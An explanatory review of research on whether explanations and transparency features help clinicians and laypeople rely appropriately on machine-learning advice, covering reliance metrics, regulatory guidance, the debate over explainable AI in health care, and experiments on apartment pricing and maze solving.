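# Does Transparency Help People Rely on Machine-Learning Predictions in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Decisions?

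## What reliance and transparency mean and how they are measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a dose. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which developers train a model on past cases to make predictions about new ones. In a typical case, a doctor reads the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. The model predicts pneumonia, and a box on the image marks the region the prediction is based on. The doctor can accept or reject the advice and is responsible for the diagnosis either way.

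Developers add transparency features to help doctors follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments on simple tasks, such as guessing the price of an apartment, mostly found no such benefit. Some researchers argue that the benefit should appear when the task is hard for the user, either because reaching an answer takes a lot of effort (task complexity) or because several answers remain plausible however much effort the user makes (decision difficulty). To test that idea in medicine, researchers need to define good reliance and decide how to measure it, and they have not always done so in the same way.

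### Reliance and its errors

A person relies on a model when they act on its advice. Overreliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, as when the model predicts pneumonia and the doctor prescribes antibiotics, but the shadow on the X-ray is fluid from a failing heart. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when the patient does have pneumonia but the doctor dismisses the prediction and sends the patient home. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. To do this deliberately, the doctor needs a way to verify the advice against their own knowledge, the case itself or the explanation.

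People can't be expected to score perfectly, because some model errors may be undetectable. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to spot, from random errors, which have none. If all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the model if it is more accurate than you on average, and never to follow it otherwise. Judging case by case improves on this policy only if some of the errors are detectable, and an explanation can help only if it makes them easier to detect.

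Under US law, transparency helps determine whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out four conditions that software must meet to avoid this regulation. One is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another excludes software that analyzes medical images, so the X-ray model remains a regulated device with or without its box. The review condition makes most sense if clinicians check the basis of a recommendation when they can see it, which experiments can test.

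### Kinds of transparency

Regulators use "transparency" broadly. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, uses it to cover clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and "logic", meaning how the device reached an output. Experiments mostly concern the logic. In that narrower sense, transparency means showing users how a model works or why it made a given prediction. An explanation is anything shown beside a prediction to tell users why the model made it.

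The simplest form of transparency is a model that people can read. The Centor score for strep throat gives points for a handful of findings, such as fever and the absence of a cough, and a clinician can add them up by hand. Most machine-learning models are too complicated for that, so developers attach an explanation afterwards. One common kind lists feature contributions. Next to a 30% risk of sepsis, for example, the screen might show that a high lactate level added twelve percentage points and a normal blood pressure took off four. These numbers describe, often only approximately, how the model calculated the risk, not what is causing the patient's illness. For images, the equivalent is a marked region, such as a box on an X-ray or a heat map over a mole. It shows the doctor where to look, but a box over the lower lung does not show whether the shadow inside it is infection or fluid.

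Software can also show similar cases, such as earlier X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and let the doctor judge how closely they resemble the new one. Or it can display a confidence score, such as 82%. A confidence score is a form of transparency but hardly an explanation, since it gives the doctor no reason for the prediction.

Language models can also provide citations and written reasons, such as a paragraph on why a rash fits one type of rosacea better than another. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources it retrieved. A citation lets the doctor check the answer against a source outside the model, but it does not necessarily show how the model reached that answer, and the answer may not reflect the source.

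Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, like the box on this patient's X-ray. A global explanation concerns the whole model, including which findings it weighs most heavily across all patients, what data it learned from, and how often it is right. The Centor score provides both, because the list of points is the whole model and one patient's points explain that patient's score. Local explanations seem more useful at first for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of advice, but a global one can show a doctor that the model may be unreliable for a whole class of cases, such as children if the training data contained few of them.

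### Measuring what people do with advice

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. It reveals little alone, because a user who follows an accurate model blindly will score high on agreement and on accuracy too. Researchers therefore split the cases by whether the advice was right:

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

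underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most of them with laypeople. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. There is less evidence about clinicians' reliance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, but only 18 recorded what clinicians did with the advice, and only two of those separately measured agreement with incorrect advice.

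Agreement with wrong advice is an imperfect measure of overreliance. Suppose a doctor thinks a clear X-ray shows pneumonia, then sees the model make the same mistake. If the doctor keeps that answer, the case counts as overreliance, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Researchers therefore need to know what the doctor would have answered alone. They usually ask participants to record a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step design. However, a doctor who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from one who sees the image and the prediction together.

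Where the answer is a number, such as a dose or a probability, the two-step design yields the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), physicians estimated critically ill patients' chances of survival before and after seeing a computed probability. If a physician starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 52%, the estimate has moved 12 of the 30 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means the physician adopted it in full. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

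Averages of this measure can mislead. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice-taking as a choice between ignoring the advice, adopting it, and compromising. A mean of 0.4 across ten physicians could therefore come from ten people each moving two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or from four who adopted it and six who ignored it. The measure also doesn't account for the quality of the advice. A high weight is welcome when the advised dose is right but dangerous when it is wrong, so a researcher interested in appropriate reliance has to compute the measure separately for good and bad advice.

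For answers that are either right or wrong, such as most diagnoses, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that about half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review now use. A first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, and build their rates from the rest:

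relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and the two can differ widely. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists showed relative AI reliance of about 10% and relative self-reliance of about 86%, which indicates heavy underreliance on the AI.

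An invented example shows why researchers need both. A doctor works through a set of X-rays with a model's advice. In 20 cases the doctor's first answer is wrong and the model is right, and in 10 cases the doctor is right and the model is wrong. The doctor goes through the set once without explanations and then again with them, remembering nothing from the first round.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
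|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right first answers kept | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Right first answers lost | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Net gain in right answers | 10 | 10 |
| Advice followed, of all 30 disagreements | 20 (67%) | 26 (87%) |

The explanations did not change accuracy, since 15 − 5 and 18 − 8 both equal 10. But the doctor now follows wrong advice in eight cases out of ten instead of five, and has become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, the doctor followed right advice 25 percentage points more often than wrong advice (75% against 50%). With them, the gap is only 10 points (90% against 80%). The explanations made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, make the general point that a gain in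 accuracy can come from accepting more right advice or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong, and that accuracy alone does not show which has happened.

The tie at a net gain of 10 also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the same doctor moves to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, and the model is now wrong in 20 of the disagreements instead of 10. If the rates stay the same, the net gain is 15 − 10 = 5 without explanations and 18 − 16 = 2 with them, so explanations reduce the gain. If the model were wrong in only five, explanations would increase the gain slightly. An accuracy result from one experiment therefore applies to another setting only if the model errs about as often there, and on similar cases.

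For reliance to count as appropriate, Schemmer and colleagues also require the person and the model together to do better than either would alone. The invented doctor doesn't meet this requirement in either round. The doctor gets 20 of the 30 disagreements right each time (15 + 5, then 18 + 2), the same number as following the model in all 30 would have produced.

The rates use only a fraction of the data, because good doctors and good models do not often disagree. Of the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected from physicians, 171 counted toward relative AI reliance and 48 toward relative self-reliance. Relative self-reliance, the rate that matters most for safety, is thus usually the less precise estimate. Experimenters can make the rates more precise by choosing more cases where the model fails, but the model then performs much worse in the experiment than it would in use. Schemmer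 and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but half of the advice that participants saw was wrong.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the system, which is easier than tracking their decisions. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for distinguishing trust, an attitude that should be measured with a questionnaire, from reliance, a behavior that researchers can observe. A hurried doctor may follow a dose recommendation from software they distrust, and a doctor who generally trusts the software may reject its advice about a particular patient. Scharowski and colleagues also show how confusing the two makes the evidence on transparency harder to interpret. They discuss one experiment in which explanations increased "trust", measured as the share of predictions people followed, and another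 in which explanations left "trust" unchanged, measured by a survey. These findings don't conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

Ratings of trust and reliance are only loosely related to behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. Sometimes ratings and behavior conflict. Clinicians in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave some of the AI advice lower trust ratings than they gave the Centor score, yet were more likely to agree with the AI.

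Even a perfect correlation would not make trust ratings a good measure of appropriate reliance. A participant typically gives one rating for the whole system, whereas appropriate reliance means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Two doctors could both rate their trust at six out of seven while one catches most of the system's errors and the other catches none.

### The prediction-only control

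Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 82% with a model that gives a prediction and marks regions on the image to explain it. The improvement could come entirely from the prediction. To measure what the marked regions add, a study needs a control group that sees the same predictions without them. If that group also reaches 82%, the regions added nothing to accuracy, and if it reaches 85%, the regions lowered accuracy.

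Schemmer and colleagues showed one group only the model's verdict and another group the verdict with the influential words highlighted. Laxar and colleagues likewise gave physicians advice from one of two systems, only one of which provided explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' study, by contrast, physicians answered alone and then saw the language model's answer together with its citations, so the change in their accuracy reflects the combined effect of the answer and the citations. Sorting the decisions by whether the physician found the citations supportive does not isolate the citations' effect, because well-supported answers may belong to easier questions.

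The control condition also has to match the other condition in everything except the explanation. If one group sees marked regions and a confidence figure while the other sees only a diagnosis, any difference between the groups could be due to the confidence figure. Comparing a readable scoring rule with an opaque neural network has a similar flaw, because the two will often give different advice about the same patient.

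## The argument that explanations help more when the task is hard

Most early experiments found no benefit from explanations, and many researchers blamed human psychology. They said that people avoid mental effort, anchor on the first answer they see, and become more trusting just because an explanation is present. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, and that people choose differently when the effort or benefits involved change. They point out that people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss, and that they overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them.

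### The choice between relying and checking

The argument is based on an idea from behavioral economics, that people put in mental effort only when the reward justifies it. Someone who receives advice from a model can rely on it, do the task alone, or verify the advice. Relying on the advice takes almost no effort, but the user will repeat the model's errors. Doing the task alone takes the full effort. Verifying a prediction that comes without an explanation often takes just as much, because the only way to check it is to work out the answer. People weigh these options, mostly without deliberate calculation, and choose the one that seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

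In this account, an explanation can reduce overreliance by making a prediction easier to check. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, the user has no new reason to check, and overreliance does not change. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this happened in many earlier experiments. In one, participants judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the explanation listed the ingredients, which took about as much work to go through as judging the meal directly. In another, the explanation of a reading-comprehension answer took about as much effort to read as the passage. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few methods that make checking much less work than the task itself.

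If this argument is right, the harder a task is, the more explanations should reduce overreliance compared with showing the AI's predictions alone. Overreliance should also fall as explanations become easier to understand and as a right answer becomes more valuable to the user. Vasconcelos and colleagues used money to test the effect of a more valuable answer, and suggest that high stakes in fields such as medicine would work similarly. They also predict that people will value an explanation more when the task is harder or the explanation is simpler. Their experiments, in which online workers solved mazes with a simulated AI, mostly supported these predictions.

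Explanations help more on harder tasks only if they stay easy to check. A highlighted route through a maze stays fairly easy to check, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. A written justification of a treatment plan may become harder to check, because a patient with more illnesses needs a longer justification.

### An illustration with numbers

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their framework in words, but an example with invented numbers makes it easier to see when an explanation changes behavior. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer 0, with effort measured in the same units. If the model is right 80% of the time, relying on it yields 0.80 on average.

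On an easy task, working alone and checking the explanation each give 95% accuracy and take 0.05 units of effort. On a complex task, working alone still gives 95% accuracy but takes 0.40 units, while checking still takes 0.05. If the explanation is laborious to read, checking takes 0.40 units too. On an uncertain task, even a careful check gives only 82% accuracy, and working alone is no more accurate and takes no less effort.

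| Task | Rely | Work alone | Check the explanation | Best choice without an explanation | Best choice with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | Work alone | Work alone or check |
| Complex | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | Rely | Check |
| Complex, laborious explanation | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | Rely | Rely |
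| Uncertain | 0.80 | At most 0.77 | 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77 | Rely | Rely |

The explanation changes the user's choice only when the task is complex and the explanation is easy. In that case, a user with an explanation gets 95% of answers right, while a user without one accepts all of the model's errors and gets 80% right. On the easy task the explanation doesn't help, because the user would have done the work anyway.

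The comparison between checking and relying comes down to one inequality. Checking is worthwhile when

(accuracy after checking − accuracy of the model) × value of a right answer > cost of checking

The left side is 0.15 × 1 on the complex task, which exceeds the checking effort of 0.05, but only 0.02 × 1 on the uncertain task. An explanation can therefore fail because it takes too much effort to check, or because checking it leaves the user hardly more accurate than the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on the effort. They acknowledge that they don't know whether their results extend to high-stakes tasks or to tasks with no clear right answer.

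The same arithmetic suggests that high stakes have mixed effects. If a right answer is worth 10 instead of 1, checking becomes the better choice on the uncertain task (8.15 against 8.00), but accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%. On the complex task, working alone is now worth 9.10, so a careful user does that even without an explanation. The explanation still saves that user effort, but it prevents no errors. This assumes that the user has time to make the effort. A doctor with a full waiting room may not, in which case the explanation could prevent errors.

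### What it takes to verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard computational puzzle. Coloring the points of a network in three colors so that no two linked points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each link once. A highlighted route through a maze likewise lets the user confirm that the maze has an exit. If the route crosses a wall, the model made a mistake, but the maze may still have an exit.

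Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld give the example of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review does little to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to pan the film. The box on a chest X-ray is more like the highlighting in the film review.

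Even when an explanation can't confirm an answer, it might reveal a mistake. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights an artifact outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look credible. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and the radiologist may then reject a correct diagnosis. A radiologist who rejects the advice also still has to read the scan from scratch.

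To support their theory, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments and check each for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either alone. The teams achieved it in all five cases where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed, because predictions with confidence scores had also been enough. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were available, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Only one of the 29 results, on treating sepsis, comes from a clinical task. An explanation could also reduce overreliance without producing complementary performance, which is a demanding standard.

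Fok and Weld disagree with Vasconcelos and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. They accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if verification remains incomplete, and they cite the maze experiments as support. The two groups differ on how often this happens. Vasconcelos and colleagues see hard tasks as promising for explanations, whereas Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, however hard the task is.

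### Task complexity and decision difficulty

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) distinguish decision difficulty from task complexity in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. A bigger maze is more complex, but it still has one clear solution that anyone can find by searching long enough. Their example of decision difficulty is medical imaging, where two scans can be equally complex but the diagnosis much less clear for one of them.

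A good explanation can help with a complex task because users can recognize the right answer when they see it, and the explanation saves them from searching for it. It is less likely to help with a difficult decision, because users have no firm view of the right answer and so, Zhang and colleagues suggest, have nothing to check the advice against. In their experiment, laypeople guessed people's professions from short biographies, and explanations reduced overreliance when the decisions were easy but not when they were difficult.

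Medical cases can be hard in both ways. Finding a small nodule in a scan with hundreds of images is complex, and so is checking a list of twelve drugs for dangerous combinations. If the model marks the nodule or names two drugs that are dangerous together, the doctor can check that finding in seconds. A scan with no mark helps less, because the doctor would have to search all of it to confirm that the model had missed nothing. Deciding whether the nodule is cancer is hard in the other way, because the scan may not settle the question however long the doctor looks at it.

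*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to take a biopsy. A heat map that highlights the lesion adds nothing new at this point, but it might have been valuable earlier if the radiologist had overlooked the lesion. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on which step the doctor finds hard, and a study that reports only the final diagnosis may not reveal this.

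A diagnosis also usually involves comparing possible conditions. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the user has to find the exit with the shortest route. They conjecture that showing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the user would still have to work out the other two. They expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would help. Similarly, a box that supports pneumonia gives the doctor no evidence about heart failure. An explanation that set out the findings for and against each diagnosis might make the choice easier, though it would take longer to read.

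Some tools try to give doctors evidence to check a prediction against. Zhang and colleagues mention references to medical literature and diagrams of heart murmurs, which are forms of evidence that clinicians already know. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a system that retrieves images with similar labels and leaves the clinician to judge whether they match the new chest X-ray. Accuracy rose with this system, particularly among radiologists who had low confidence in their decisions. If low confidence reflects a hard decision, this result suggests that Zhang and colleagues' finding applies to explanations of how the model works and may not apply to other kinds of evidence.

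In some uncertain cases, no better evidence could reveal the answer in time. Two patients with the same test results may receive the same prediction of survival, and one may live while the other dies. Fok and Weld use a similar example about loans to criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance. If two applicants look identical and only one repays, accepting the model's advice counts as appropriate for one and as an error for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy, which is sound if the user accepts advice whenever the model is more likely than the user to be right. By that standard, the user who relies on the model in the uncertain task above is behaving sensibly, and some of the overreliance that researchers measure on uncertain medical cases may also be sensible.

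### The dispute over explanations in health care

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on current explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). According to the summary in a reply by Cinà, Röber and colleagues, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), they argued that explanations can be useful for understanding how a model behaves in general, but not for deciding about an individual patient. On their account, users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so they fall back on an intuition that the explanation doesn't justify.

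Afroogh and colleagues add a technical reason to doubt explanations in hard cases. Many methods explain a complex model with a simpler approximation, which tends to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the patient's data would change the prediction. Doctors would most want an explanation in these unclear cases. People also tend to interpret an ambiguous heat map favorably, assuming that the model used the feature they would have used themselves. A radiologist may see diseased tissue in a highlighted area when the model was responding to an imaging artifact. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a more recent paper, still lists instability, limited fidelity to the model and insufficient clinical validation among the weaknesses of current methods.

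Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's outputs and certify it, so that users can rely on its record without understanding how it works. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. But certification applies to the system as a whole, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the model is right about a particular patient.

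Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument about individual patients applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so when a heat map highlights a kidney-shaped area, nobody can be sure that the model recognized a kidney. Each entry in a health record, however, means something to a clinician. If an explanation names body mass index and glucose as the main reasons for a prediction, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense for the patient. The doctor might also notice that the model treated a worrying lab result as harmless, and decide not to trust the prediction.

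Cinà and colleagues think the remedy for misread explanations is better training, as it is for p-values. Researchers often misuse p-values, but few conclude that science should abandon significance tests. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines. They see no need to choose between explanations and clinical trials, since developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

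The point about health records is good, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Knowing that a model used glucose lets a doctor check whether the reason is plausible, but a prediction with a plausible reason can still be wrong. The explanation helps most when the model has made a mistake that a clinician would recognize, such as ignoring an alarming result. Cinà and colleagues offer arguments, not an experiment, so they do not show how often clinicians would catch such mistakes or reject good advice because the explanation looked odd.

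The two sides of the dispute agree on some uses of explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, describes auditing and monitoring as proper uses, and Cinà and colleagues defend explanations partly on the same grounds. The two sides still disagree about whether a doctor should use an explanation to judge advice about one patient. Even on that question, the defenders have become more cautious. The 2022 preprint of *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, by Cinà and colleagues, called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control"; the published version calls it "a useful tool". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) likewise calls explanations useful but not a "silver bullet".

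### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation may make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not the advice is right. This possible harm is missing from the argument so far, in which an unhelpful explanation only wastes some time. Fok and Weld cite studies in which adding an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Afroogh and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as placebos that contained no useful information.

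When explanations persuade people to accept a model's advice, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in studies using tasks that people and models performed about equally well, explanations seemed to make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

An explanation that makes checking easier can also undo that benefit by persuading the user not to check. In the complex task above, checking is worth 0.90 and relying is worth 0.80. Suppose a fluent explanation convinces the user that the model is right 95% of the time, when it is still right only 80% of the time. Relying now seems to be worth 0.95, so the user stops checking.

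The evidence is mixed on how often explanations act as a signal to trust the model. In the maze experiments, people overrelied on the model about as much with written directions that were tedious to follow as with predictions alone, which suggests that explanations don't always have this effect. But Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately minimized other influences on trust, for instance by not telling participants how accurate the model was. Their explanations also made errors visible, because the route to a wrong exit always passed through a wall, whereas a box on an X-ray has no comparable sign that the prediction is wrong.

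## Experiments with laypeople on easy and hard tasks

### Pricing apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online workers estimated what apartments had sold for, which takes no special training and is similar to what many people have done while looking for a home. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

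The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight features of each, including floor area, distance from the subway, and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used all eight features. A simpler version used only bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. About half of the participants who had a model saw its weights, and the rest saw only its predicted price. With one exception, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding, so the participants who saw only the price served as a control. Another group had no model.

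In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Two measures come from these answers:

simulation error = distance between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of it

deviation = distance between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price

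A low simulation error means that the participant knows what the model will do, and a low deviation means that the participant follows it.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. But they did not follow the model more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, they deviated from its predictions about as much as people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights deviated from theirs (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped, because its average error was smaller than the participants'.

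Participants said they were more confident in the simple, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is another case in which people's ratings did not match their behavior, although the difference in confidence did not reappear when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment.

The last two apartments had odd layouts. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced both much too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the two-feature version, the three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price, more than the whole floor area did. People who could see the weights could have noticed this, while the others had to judge the final price by common sense alone.

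People did better when the weights were hidden. On the three-bathroom apartment, those who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003). The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the advice, but those who saw them gave estimates further from the true sale price. Participants with any version of the model also did worse on that apartment than the group without a model.

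New York prices might have confused people who live elsewhere, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical American homes. The results were nearly the same.

### Why people missed errors when they could see the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues next tried the two-step design with 1,000 new participants. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew they would get advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one (p = 0.205). Telling people the advice came from a human expert made no difference either. Visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the prices of the odd apartments.

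They suggest two reasons for this change. One is information overload. A screen full of numbers takes attention away from the apartment, so people may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. People who have already priced the apartment themselves have looked at it at least once.

The other reason is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number already in view. In the earlier experiments, participants made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the weights guessed the model's inflated price fairly accurately, so the number on their screen was high. People who didn't know the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and that lower number may have helped them price the apartment.

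The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and with it this source of anchoring. All participants used the two-feature model, with or without visible weights. The experiment again included two odd apartments. Both had one bedroom and three bathrooms, but one had only 350 square feet. For these apartments, half of the participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

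Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before (p < 0.001 for both apartments), so anchoring on their own guesses can't fully explain this. The message led people to move further from the model's price. Among people who saw the message, visible weights made no significant difference for the larger apartment (p = 0.996) or the smaller one (p = 0.101).

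This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. The message told people what was odd and what to do about it, so it might have helped even if the problem had nothing to do with attention. Before the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noted that people may follow a model more when they understand how it reached its answer. A price that visibly adds up may look justified even when one of the weights makes no sense for the apartment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure what people looked at.

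The amount of detail also seems to matter. In the first two experiments, of all the groups with a model, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing its predictions, followed its good predictions least closely and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. They suggest that software might hide a model's weights until the user asks for them, flag unusual cases, and ask users for their own estimate first.

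The visible weights were useful to one group, the researchers themselves, who saw from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments accordingly. The researchers had time to study the whole model and were looking for its faults. Both sides of the dispute in health care accept using explanations for this kind of auditing.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they tested one kind of model on one task, and that results may differ for domain experts or for decisions in fields such as medicine. They also did not vary the task's difficulty, which should matter most if people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefits.

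### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they could make the task harder without changing anything else. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. Someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong prediction only 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question, so guessing was less likely to be mistaken for overreliance. The simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The five studies had 731 participants in total.

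In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's prediction, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Some participants solved small mazes (10 by 10 cells) and medium ones (25 by 25), while others solved only large ones (50 by 50). Among people who saw only predictions, overreliance was much higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance when mazes were small or medium, but reduced it when they were large.

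The estimates below come from Study 1 and two later studies on the difficulty of the explanation and pay. They are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. A larger number means a larger reduction in overreliance, and an interval that includes zero means there may have been no reduction.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimated reduction | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
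| Highlighted route instead of prediction only (Study 1) | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of prediction only (Study 1) | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route instead of prediction only (Study 1) | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions (Study 2) | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions (Study 2) | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
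| Highlighted route instead of prediction only (Study 4) | Large | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Pay of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 (Study 4) | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The benefit on large mazes is well supported, since Study 4 found it again with new participants. Whether the benefit grows with maze size is less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too, and the data do not rule one out. The three estimates rise in the predicted order, but the intervals for medium and large mazes overlap a good deal, and the paper reports comparisons only within each size, not a direct test of whether the effect differed between sizes.

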